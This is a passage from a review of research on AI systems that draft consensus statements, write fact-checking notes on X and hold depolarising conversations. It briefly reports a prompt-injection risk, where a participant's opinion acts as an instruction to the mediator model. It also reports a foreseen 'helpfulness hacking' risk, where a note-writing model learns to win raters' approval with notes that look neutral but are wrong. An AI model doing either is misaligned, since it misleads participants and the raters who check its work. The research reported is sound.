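Here p is the probability that the member's model gives each word. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among three equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search had an average perplexity of 2.87 and the look-ahead version 4.18. Generating four ordinary drafts and keeping the best averaged 6.35, and a prompted version of the Habermas Machine averaged 9.67.

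This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the statements, stood in for the members and scored the results. The search also directly optimised the measure that Blair and Larson used to judge it. In further tests, a different model, Gemma 2, wrote the statements. When Llama scored them, beam search averaged 10.16, worse than the 7.67 for the best of five ordinary drafts. The best of fifty drafts beat beam search whether Gemma, Llama or GPT-4.1 was the judge. Widening the beam from four partial drafts to eight made the results worse, perhaps because the search was throwing out drafts that start badly but end well.

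For now, the simpler method of writing many drafts and keeping the one that best serves the worst-off member looks at least as good. Both methods depend on whether a model's word probabilities predict what a person would accept. Blair and Larson checked this against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion and found a correlation they call "somewhat low". The correlation rose as the model received more of each person's written opinion, which is a good reason to ask participants for more than a sentence.

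They also ran the search on the opinions of 41 people about improving life in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The resulting statement called for affordable housing, better public transport, mental health services, better roads and an inclusive community. Few residents would object to that list, but it gives the council little idea of what to do first.

### Several statements instead of one

When no single text can fit everyone without becoming a list, an organiser can ask for several texts. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) describes a process for producing a slate, a short set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent about 20 people. A simple method is to find a statement that about 20 people strongly support, set those people aside, and repeat with the rest.

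The process relies on a language model for two jobs, which Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, describe as writing new statements and predicting how participants would judge them. Fish and colleagues first prove that the slate would be representative if the model did both jobs perfectly, and then test how close a real model comes. Separating the mathematics from the model makes it easier to find the fault when something goes wrong. Blair and Larson object that the proof still depends on a model finding the best possible statement when asked.

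Fish and colleagues surveyed people about abortion policy and extracted a slate of five statements. They then showed the slate to a representative sample of 100 Americans, 84 of whom felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by it. This result comes from real people, unlike the results of Chooi and colleagues on the same topic.

But it doesn't measure common ground, because a person can feel perfectly represented by one statement and detest the other four. Chooi and colleagues point out that a slate protects minorities by giving them a statement of their own, so none of its statements has to bring people together. A slate is most useful for accurately showing how a group disagrees, for instance before the group tries to write a joint text or after it has tried and failed.

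### Swiss parties and their press releases

Political parties face a similar problem when they publish a position, because their members disagree. The doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) compared Swiss parties' press releases with statements a model wrote to bridge the factions inside each party. The study covered six parties and twelve proposals put to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

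Gudiño-Rosero built simulated versions of 138 lawmakers using speeches, votes and party documents from 2003 to 2023. For each proposal, a mediating model read the simulated lawmakers' positions and wrote four short candidate statements. The simulated lawmakers commented on each candidate, and software converted their verdicts into ratings from 1 to 5. The candidate with the highest average rating went back to the mediator, along with the comments on it, for the next of five rounds.

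To score a text, Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted the share of factions whose average rating of it was at least 3.75. The first column of results in the table shows how often the model's statements met this threshold in clearly more factions than the press release did. The second repeats the test using model-generated ratings based on the lawmakers' actual speeches about the proposals. The third shows the correlation between the two kinds of rating for the press releases, where 1 would be perfect.

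| Party | Model's statements clearly ahead | Ahead using speech-based ratings | Correlation between ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

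The model's statements were clearly ahead in 47 of 62 comparisons, but there are good reasons not to conclude that it outperformed human writers. The mediator had several rounds of feedback from the same simulated lawmakers who scored the statements, while the press officers had none. The ratings matched the speeches poorly for the Centre and the Swiss People's Party, and the Liberals' result mostly disappears when the ratings are based on speeches. As Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges, press releases also have other purposes, such as persuading voters and showing a united front.

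The scores don't show how much detail a statement leaves out. The Centre opposed a proposed climate fund, and its press release gave the cost, up to 9.5 billion francs a year, and the amount the government already spends. The model's statement also opposed the fund. It acknowledged the importance of climate protection and social justice, mentioned the burden on cantons and households, and called for "targeted, efficient, transparent, and legally accountable measures". More factions might see their concerns in it, but it gives none of the figures. Gudiño-Rosero warns that a statement that merges minority concerns into one voice can hide disagreements that voters need to know about.

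None of this tests bridging between opposing parties, since every statement was for a single party. But the thesis raises a problem for any prompted mediator. Participants' opinions become part of the model's prompt, so a participant can write an opinion that acts as an instruction and biases the statement in their favor. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in Britain and found that models that reason before answering resist them better.

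### Drafting joint demands in wartime

The project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used language models in a real conflict. Konya and colleagues ran it from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. They prompted GPT-4 models that had no special training, and people checked the models' output.

Each round of the process had four steps. Participants answered questions anonymously online and voted on one another's answers. Software picked out the answers with support on every side. GPT-4 then listed the distinct ideas in those answers and wrote a clear version of each, with instructions to keep the participants' own words. People from each side reviewed the drafts, and then the participants voted on them. The organisers kept AI out of the final vote so that anyone could check the count.

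The organisers began with a separate dialogue for each group about its values and "red lines". Israeli Jews went first, then Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, then Palestinian citizens of Israel. The first group had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organisers thought this should be Israeli Jews because of the imbalance of power. Some results were encouraging. For example, Palestinians said they would not accept calls for forced displacement from the other side, and Israeli Jews had independently said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

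One of the most useful pieces of wording came from a conversation between people rather than from a model. The Israeli participants had listed justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers worried that this would also rule out discussing why the attack had happened. They agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, which means claiming that it was morally right, from explaining what caused it. Participants used this distinction for the rest of the project.

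The organisers also tested prompts in English, Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic. Native speakers who did not know which prompt had produced which statement always preferred statements from prompts in their own language. Using an English prompt for a group that speaks another language may therefore produce worse statements without the user noticing.

About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue. It produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent agreement on every side, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. It also produced five messages to people in the region. Support for both peoples' right to self-determination was at least 96 per cent on every side. The call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest support, at 84 per cent.

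The study had no comparison group, so the models' contribution can't be measured. The answers in the prompt already had support on every side, according to participants' votes and the software's estimates of missing votes. GPT-4 therefore probably contributed mainly speed, along with help with three languages. Konya and colleagues estimate that drafting took a few hours, whereas negotiating such wording among all the parties can take months. That allowed them to run four rounds of dialogue in one spring and summer.

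Konya and colleagues also found that people agree more easily on abstract or harmless statements than on specific ones. A system that selects only for agreement will tend towards harmless statements, but a peace agreement needs specifics. "Create an international fund to build foundations for a comprehensive solution" had at least 93 per cent support on every side, but it leaves open who would pay and what the solution would be. They want future systems to measure how concrete a statement is as well as how many people on each side accept it.

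## Machine-written fact-checking notes that opposing camps must approve

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of X (formerly Twitter), applies the idea of bridging on a public platform. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since introduced or tested their own versions.

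A note addresses a claim in a post, so it is narrower than a group's joint statement. X also publishes a note only if it meets a fixed standard, whereas the Habermas Machine always picks a winning statement.

### How the formula scores a note

The formula comes from Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter's own researchers. It predicts the rating that a particular person will give a particular note:

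predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ (mu) is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
- i_u is the rater's own term, which is higher for people who rate most notes helpful.
- i_n is the note's own term, and it decides whether X shows the note.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

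The software receives no data on which party a rater supports. It converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, then searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint scores.

The search also penalizes large values, by 0.15 times the square of each plain term but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint score. It therefore favors explaining praise by a shared viewpoint, and the note's own term rises only when viewpoint can't account for the praise. Under the 2022 rules, a note needed a term of at least 0.40 to appear. A note with a term of −0.08 or lower was marked not helpful, and one with a term in between needed more ratings.

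Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and that everyone in camp A has a viewpoint score of 1 and everyone in camp B a score of −1. Two notes each receive 30 ratings, all either "helpful" or "not helpful":

| | One-sided note | Two-sided note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | 27 of 27 | 12 of 15 |
| "Helpful" ratings from camp B | 0 of 3 | 12 of 15 |
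| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint score | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note's own term | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B, which matches the ratings. The viewpoint score accounts for most of camp A's praise above the mean. For the two-sided note, the ratings don't differ by viewpoint, so the note's own term accounts for all the praise above the mean.

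If the three critics had not rated the one-sided note, it would have scored even lower, at 0.12. With no ratings from camp B, the penalties alone determine how the praise is divided, and five-sixths of it is attributed to viewpoint. Unanimous approval from one camp therefore adds very little to a note's score.

Birdwatch's original rule required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be "helpful", so it would have shown the one-sided note and held back the two-sided one. When Wojcik and colleagues compared the methods in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users, Democrats rated the new formula's selections about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten points more. In a later survey of 15,935 users, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. Evidently, a note can win approval from volunteer raters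 with differing viewpoints and still appeal more to one party's supporters among the wider public.

### Notes that run out of ratings

X's current version has a further requirement, that the note's viewpoint score lie within 0.5 of zero. It also demands more ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty now works as if every note started with about nine extra ratings that showed no helpfulness at all. For a note with k real ratings:

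note's own term = average support per rating × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

A note's average support here is what remains of its ratings after subtracting the overall mean, the raters' generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The two-sided note above has an average support of 0.50. After 30 ratings it would now score 0.38, and it would need 36 ratings of the same quality in total to appear.

This stops X from publishing a note because a few friends rated it well, but it also holds back many good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in the main scoring model. About a third had strong enough support but too few ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent received no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day. The failure to publish a note is therefore poor evidence that the two camps disagreed about it.

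Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published, and its opposition is no stronger. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Raters drawn from the wider population graded them about as highly as the notes published only under X's rule.

### From combining notes to writing them

Language models entered the system as a way to combine notes that volunteers had already written. Soham De and three co-authors presented Supernotes in 2025, after finding that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never got a published one. A language model reads the notes proposed for a post and writes several combined versions. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate each version, and Supernotes keeps the version with the best predicted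 ratings. The Habermas Machine uses the same method of generating and selecting. The tests used recruited participants away from the live site, so they couldn't show whether X's volunteers would approve the combined notes.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models write notes from scratch while only people rate them. They argued that trust in a note comes from who approves it, not who drafts it. Several of the co-authors were members of X's Community Notes team. X admitted its first AI note writer on 2 September 2025.

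Anyone can apply to run one. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the entry test, which covers a writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links and at least 98 per cent must be free of abuse. Another program checks whether the notes address the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, a writer's daily allowance depends on its hit rate:

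hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes counted

A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500.

The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. One of its models predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note. Two versions of Grok, X's language model, then research each post and write up to three drafts apiece. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed. X showed 86 per cent more notes per day, from people and machines together, in September 2026 than a year earlier. Miller and colleagues, who run the system, credit AI writers with some of this growth, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI writers' effect from other causes.

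Humans and AIs mostly covered different posts. Among posts with a published note, 42 per cent had no note from a human and 30 per cent had none from an AI.

### How each side rates the machines' notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers 31,464 AI-written notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0 per cent of them, compared with 8.9 per cent of human-written notes. For notes about politics, the figures were 15.8 and 5.7 per cent. But AI writers can only work on posts where X's users have already requested a note, while people can write notes on any post.

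Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a closer comparison by running their own AI writer on X for three months. One model searched for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. Another decided whether a note was worthwhile and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 of these notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labelled the AI notes as AI-written.

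In this comparison from Li and Bakker's study, 18.0 per cent of human notes were shown, against 13.1 per cent of AI notes. The human figure is twice the one in the R Street report, which suggests that much of the AI notes' apparent lead in that report came from the posts they were written for. However, the AI notes in Li and Bakker's study usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. This put them at a disadvantage, because the formula marks down notes with few ratings.

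Individual ratings avoid most of that problem. Li and Bakker divided raters into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups by viewpoint score, and AI notes received a larger average share of "helpful" ratings in all three. The size of the advantage varied greatly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their statistical model estimates it at about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. In a version of the model that uses each rater's exact viewpoint score, the advantage disappears at a score of about 0.55 on the right and becomes a disadvantage beyond that, while on the left it lasts until about 1. The curve is least reliable at its ends, but it doesn't support the idea that AI notes are written in a style that suits everyone equally.

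Li and Bakker also recalculated the notes' scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When one person had rated both kinds of note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71 per cent of the time. The AI note received the higher rating in 54 per cent of the remaining comparisons.

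Raters can attach reasons to their ratings, and these may explain why the AI notes did slightly better. The AI notes got more credit for good sources. Among people who gave unfavourable or mixed ratings, 15 per cent called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22 per cent for human notes. But 37 per cent said the AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26 per cent for human notes. The AI writer often took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it.

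Involving people in the drafting has not produced more published notes so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises as volunteers send suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions written by early May. The drafts improved with revision, but only 1.8 per cent of the notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. Collaborative notes attracted few raters, and only about four in ten people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

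### Scams are easy and Gaza is hard

A note's chance of publication depends heavily on its subject. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and sorted about a fifth of the notes into ten topics by keyword. The last column of the table gives the average size of the notes' viewpoint scores, ignoring which side they fall on. A higher number means the notes divided raters more sharply along the main political line.

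| Topic | Notes published | Average size of viewpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

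People on both sides want to know when a giveaway is a fraud, but on Israel and Gaza they disagree about what counts as misleading. The writers also contribute to the problem, since 71 per cent of notes lean the same way politically as their author, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Notes about Israel and Gaza have the lowest publication rate but aren't the most divisive by this measure. One reason may be that a single viewpoint score can't describe the disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos gave every rater and note a second score and found that adding it predicted ratings better. They interpret the second score as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, mainly because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine score furthest from zero on it. On Israel and Gaza, raters divide on both scores.

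This second division matters for publication. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X published 71.5 per cent of those also near neutral on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. Adding a second viewpoint score to the formula wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because the notes' own terms would remain low. X would have to decide whether agreement across one divide is enough when people remain split on the other.

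### What the rule favours, and what stays unsaid

X's daily allowance gives AI writers a reason to choose easy subjects. A writer with a hit rate of 27.2 per cent, the share of scam notes that X published, could submit 500 notes a day. At 6.3 per cent, the share for Israel and Gaza, X would probably limit it to fewer than 50. X calculates hit rates slightly differently, subtracting rejected notes and ignoring some with few ratings, but the incentive is the same. The R Street figures on political notes show that AI writers still take on hard subjects, though they have little to gain from a post on which no note is likely to satisfy both sides.

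The Community Writer applies the same pressure at almost every stage. Its developers trained one of its Grok models on what raters had found helpful. It discards drafts that resemble recent failures, and it checks the ratings of its published proposals every minute so it can delete those likely to fail. It may delete a note after only three ratings, when one camp might not have seen it at all. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, and the Community Writer used only 22 per cent of all ratings in June 2026. But it may also remove notes that would have won people over slowly.

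Li and colleagues foresaw two dangers in training models to write notes that raters approve. One is a bland style they call "optimally inoffensive". The other is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The formula can't catch such errors because it uses only the raters' judgements. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the raters, but people wrote those notes, and notes from a model trained to win raters' approval are a harder test of their judgement.

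The notes mostly leave out moral disagreement. De and colleagues found that revised collaborative notes incorporated 38 per cent of volunteers' criticisms of sources but only 1.2 per cent of their value judgements. This is reasonable for fact-checking. Both camps may accept a note saying that a photograph of a bombed street comes from a different war, but their approval doesn't show whether they agree about the war the post is about.

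Note writing has also become concentrated. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that people clearly value these notes, since raters keep approving them. But raters can only choose among the notes they are offered, so a handful of operators now have considerable influence over which claims get corrected.

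When a post has no note, readers can't tell why. The post may be accurate, nobody may have checked it, or a good note may have too few ratings. The R Street Institute points out that a note may also have dozens of mostly positive ratings that X has discounted because they came from one side. Andreou and Sirivianos cite experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate. If the same thing happens on X, notes on scams could make false posts about Gaza or immigration that lack notes seem more credible.

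## Appeals to shared identity and conversations about the other side

Two people can both rate a fact-checking note as helpful and still despise each other, so some researchers try to reduce the dislike directly. They consider a text unifying if readers feel less hostile to the other side after reading it, whether or not the two sides agree about anything.

Most of these texts depend on one of two mechanisms. An appeal to common identity reminds readers that they and their opponents belong to the same larger group, such as a nation. A correction shows readers that they are wrong about their opponents, who are often less extreme than readers imagine. Corrections should help most when readers are badly wrong, and they can't help someone who already knows what the other side thinks. An appeal to common identity doesn't need to contain new information, so it could in principle work on anyone,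 but it is easier to dismiss as a slogan.

### What works without a language model

Language models should be compared with what people can already do with a video or a page of text. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners and chose 25 with help from a panel of experts. They then randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of these treatments or to a control condition.

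People in the control condition scored 68.1 out of 100 for animosity towards the other party. Twenty-three of the 25 treatments lowered the score, and the most effective lowered it by 10.5 points. In the Niskanen Center interview *How to reduce partisan animosity*, one of the researchers says the treatments did much better than academic forecasters had predicted.

A video showing positive contact between political opponents ranked first. The next two appealed to a common identity, either the "exhausted majority" of Americans who are tired of political conflict or the nation as a whole. Sympathetic personal stories ranked fourth. An appeal to common economic interests ranked only 23rd, so appealing to common interests seems to be much less effective than appealing to a common identity.

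Five of the treatments corrected a false belief about the other party, and they ranked between fifth and 17th at reducing animosity. The one that used a chatbot to correct beliefs about policy came 16th. Corrections did better at reducing support for undemocratic practices, which Voelkel and colleagues also measured. Only six treatments reduced this support, and the most effective, with a reduction of 5.8 points, corrected people's beliefs about their opponents' attitude to democracy. Presumably some people are willing to break the rules because they expect the other party to break them first. The appeal to the exhausted majority did well against animosity but was among the least effective against undemocratic attitudes, so a text that makes people like each other more may not make them less willing to break democratic rules.

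The best treatments in the megastudy were unusually strong. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found that they reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. Dartmouth's summary of the study, *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), compares this with a 7 per cent rise in animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections.

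It can be hard to tell which mechanism a text is using. In *How Does Emphasizing Bipartisan Agreement Reduce Affective Polarization?*, Ahn and Carnahan ran an experiment with 807 people on a message stressing that the parties agree, which looks like a correction. Readers became more convinced that Republicans and Democrats have things in common outside politics, and people who believed this were warmer towards the other party. The message may therefore have worked more like an appeal to common identity, although the correlation between this belief and warmth doesn't prove that one caused the other.

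### A chatbot that talks about "us"

The theory behind identity appeals is that people favour members of their own group but can change their minds about who is a member. If a white American comes to see an immigrant as a fellow American, the immigrant should benefit from the goodwill Americans already feel towards one another. Psychologists call this the common ingroup identity model.

The theory has known difficulties. Members of a majority tend to picture the larger group as being like themselves, so they may look down on anybody who doesn't fit their idea of an American. Members of a minority may not want to give up an identity they value. Friendlier relations can also weaken the majority's motivation to address discrimination, an effect psychologists call the "irony of harmony". An appeal to a dual identity tries to avoid some of these problems by presenting immigrants as both Latin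 American and American.

Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tested both kinds of appeal, along with a version designed to divide. Their final sample was 658 white Americans who were not of Latin American origin. Each participant wrote a sentence or two about how immigrants from Latin America and other Americans could best live together. GPT-4o then talked with them for five rounds, following one of four sets of instructions:

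- In the common identity version, it stressed a shared place, shared challenges and a shared future, and played down differences.
- In the dual identity version, it argued that people can be fully American and keep their heritage, and that the country gains from this.
- In the separate identity version, it stressed language barriers, conflicting values and the difficulties of living together.
- In the control version, it changed the subject to technology in daily life.

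The table shows each version's difference from the control, measured by Cohen's d. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Common identity | Dual identity | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees immigrants as a separate group | −0.32* | −0.29* | −0.04 |
| Sees immigrants as both American and members of their own group | 0.07 | 0.39* | 0.10 |
| Sees immigrants simply as Americans | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
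| Believes that diversity is good for society | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Would give money or goods | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Would act, for example by signing a petition | 0.24* | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Signed up for emails from charities | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

Both appeals made people less likely to think of immigrants as a separate group. But the common identity appeal did not make people more likely to see immigrants simply as Americans, which was its main aim. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that a short conversation is too little to produce that change, and that accepting a dual identity is a smaller one.

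There is little sign that the new way of thinking changed what people would do. The common identity version raised willingness to act, but the four groups did not differ significantly overall. The table also contains 21 comparisons, and about one of them should look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The only behaviour measured was whether people left an email address for each of three charities that help immigrants. Participants signed up for 0.26 charities on average, and none of the conversations reliably changed that.

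The exclusions are a more serious problem. Jeboda and colleagues asked participants after the conversation what the chatbot had mainly talked about, and planned to exclude anyone who answered wrongly. In the common identity group 65 per cent answered wrongly, compared with 2 per cent in the control group. Nearly a third of the common identity group thought they had heard an argument for dual identity. Two people who read the transcripts without knowing the assigned versions confirmed that the chatbot had almost always followed its instructions. The researchers therefore kept participants who had mixed up the two appeals, but they still excluded about 35 per cent of the common identity group.

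Random assignment makes groups comparable only if roughly the same kinds of people stay in each. Here the researchers removed many people from one group and almost nobody from another, based on an answer that the conversation could affect. People who ignored or misunderstood the appeal may also have been the ones it affected least, so the results for the two appeals could be too favourable. A stricter analysis of 597 people gave similar results, but it excluded even more of the common identity group, so it doesn't remove the doubt.

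### Did the divisive version do harm?

The separate identity version didn't significantly change any outcome. This is surprising because in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot could increase belief in a conspiracy about as much as it could reduce it. Jeboda and colleagues think that one conversation may be better at weakening the boundary between groups than at strengthening it, perhaps because people resist openly hostile descriptions of others.

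The divisive chatbot's arguments might do more damage where they are new. The researchers ran the experiment during a period of intense political rhetoric against Latin American immigration, and participants often raised legal status in their first message, so many of them may already have heard all of the chatbot's arguments.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest harm. People who had the divisive conversation signed up for 0.17 charities on average, against 0.27 in the control group. The margin of error for this difference runs from 0.25 fewer sign-ups to 0.06 more. Within the divisive condition, participants whose own messages sounded more like the chatbot's argument were less willing to help immigrants. The chatbot may have persuaded them, or they may have already been unwilling to help and so found it easy to agree with.

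The experiment included no Latin American immigrants, so it can't show whether they would welcome either appeal. A text that makes the majority feel generous doesn't unite the two groups if the minority finds it patronising. Earlier research cited by Jeboda and colleagues suggests that minorities tend to prefer the dual version.

### Taking a refugee's place

Interventions featuring sympathetic individuals did well in the megastudy, and a chatbot can go further by asking people to imagine being such a person. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, tested this approach alongside others in three experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. One chatbot led participants through a first-person story in which they played a refugee. Another encouraged empathy with refugees' experiences, a third interviewed participants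 about their own views, and a fourth corrected false beliefs about refugees. None of the chatbots appealed to a common identity.

The table gives changes in percentage points compared with a chatbot that talked about everyday life. "Support" covers willingness to help refugees and a sense of responsibility for them, while "policy" means agreement with policies that favour them. Asterisks again mark statistically significant results.

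| Conversation | Support, Britain | Support, Kenya | Policy, Britain | Policy, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 9.7* | 12.6* | 5.7* | 6.0* |
| Empathy | 3.6* | 5.6* | 2.5* | 5.7* |
| Interview | 2.9* | 5.5* | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Correction | 1.1 | 6.9* | 1.3 | 6.4* |

Role-play was clearly the best way to raise support in Britain, where it beat a printed-style flyer of arguments by 7.5 points. The interaction itself therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of the arguments. Correction had no measurable effect in Britain but worked in Kenya. It's unclear why, and the Kenyan experiment had only 250 people across all conditions, so its figures are rough.

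People became more willing to help refugees, but none of the conversations significantly improved what they thought of refugees, for instance whether they saw them as a threat. Bashardoust and colleagues take this as a sign that such perceptions are stable. The measurement may partly explain the result, since they used a five-point scale for perceptions and a 0–100 slider for support, and the estimates for perceptions were less precise. Role-play in Britain improved perceptions by 3.9 points, but this could be due to chance.

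Whether this counts as unifying is debatable, because refugee policy is a political dispute and the chatbots moved people towards one side of it. A voter who wants to admit fewer refugees could reasonably see the role-play as campaigning. An experiment on unity would also have to examine how supporters and opponents of admitting refugees treat each other. Newly converted supporters could plausibly become less patient with opponents.

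### Talking to a stand-in for the other party

The most direct way to correct partisans' beliefs about their opponents is for them to meet some, but most would rather not. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this reluctance. They repeatedly asked 608 people to choose between discussing immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a given number of minutes. Participants had to carry out their last choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly. On average, they found three minutes with a human opponent as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes when the opponent was a chatbot.

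This matters because a correction can't work on people who refuse to hear it. The researchers therefore used chatbots as stand-ins, with a short instruction to answer as a typical Democrat or Republican. The five studies had 3,960 participants in total.

In one study, 500 people estimated how the other party's supporters would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Republicans were nearly right about Democrats, but Democrats were badly wrong about Republicans, thinking they opposed such products when the average Republican was moderately in favour. After people talked for ten minutes with a chatbot speaking as a supporter of the other party, their estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on average, and their warmth towards that party had risen by 4.3 points. Democrats, whose first estimates were less accurate, improved more on both measures.

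The chatbots represented both parties poorly, giving more extreme answers than real partisans did. On the same six questions, the Republican chatbot averaged 3.08 and real Republicans averaged 3.73, while the Democratic chatbot averaged 4.58 and real Democrats averaged 4.15.

People's beliefs still became more accurate because, as Lira Luttges and colleagues put it, a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner. Suppose a Democrat guesses that Republicans average 2.6, when the true figure is 3.73. Moving towards a chatbot's figure of 3.08 makes the guess more accurate. But if the Democrat had guessed 3.6, moving towards 3.08 would make the guess less accurate. An uncalibrated chatbot could therefore mislead people on any subject where they already understand their opponents fairly well. Giving it real survey answers to work from would clearly help.

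### Was it the information or the company?

The rise of 4.3 points comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Lira Luttges and colleagues addressed this with an experiment on 679 Democrats. Some talked to the Republican chatbot, others debated cats and dogs with a nonpolitical chatbot, and the rest played Space Invaders. Afterwards, the first group rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100 for warmth. The other two groups rated them 17.0 and 17.1, so a pleasant chat with a machine isn't enough to explain the difference.

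To find out what made people warm to the other party, the researchers had another model score 4,012 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the political chatbots scored 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes about the other party, compared with 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs chatbot. Differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent. In the experiment with Space Invaders, the chatbot that argued about pets came across as slightly more empathic than the Republican one, but it produced no extra warmth. People whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to warm more to the other party.

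These results fit the idea that the effect comes from correcting stereotypes. But a chatbot discussing cats and dogs has little chance to contradict a stereotype about Republicans, so the difference in scores was almost guaranteed. A more convincing test would compare two equally polite Republican chatbots, only one of which says what Democrats expect.

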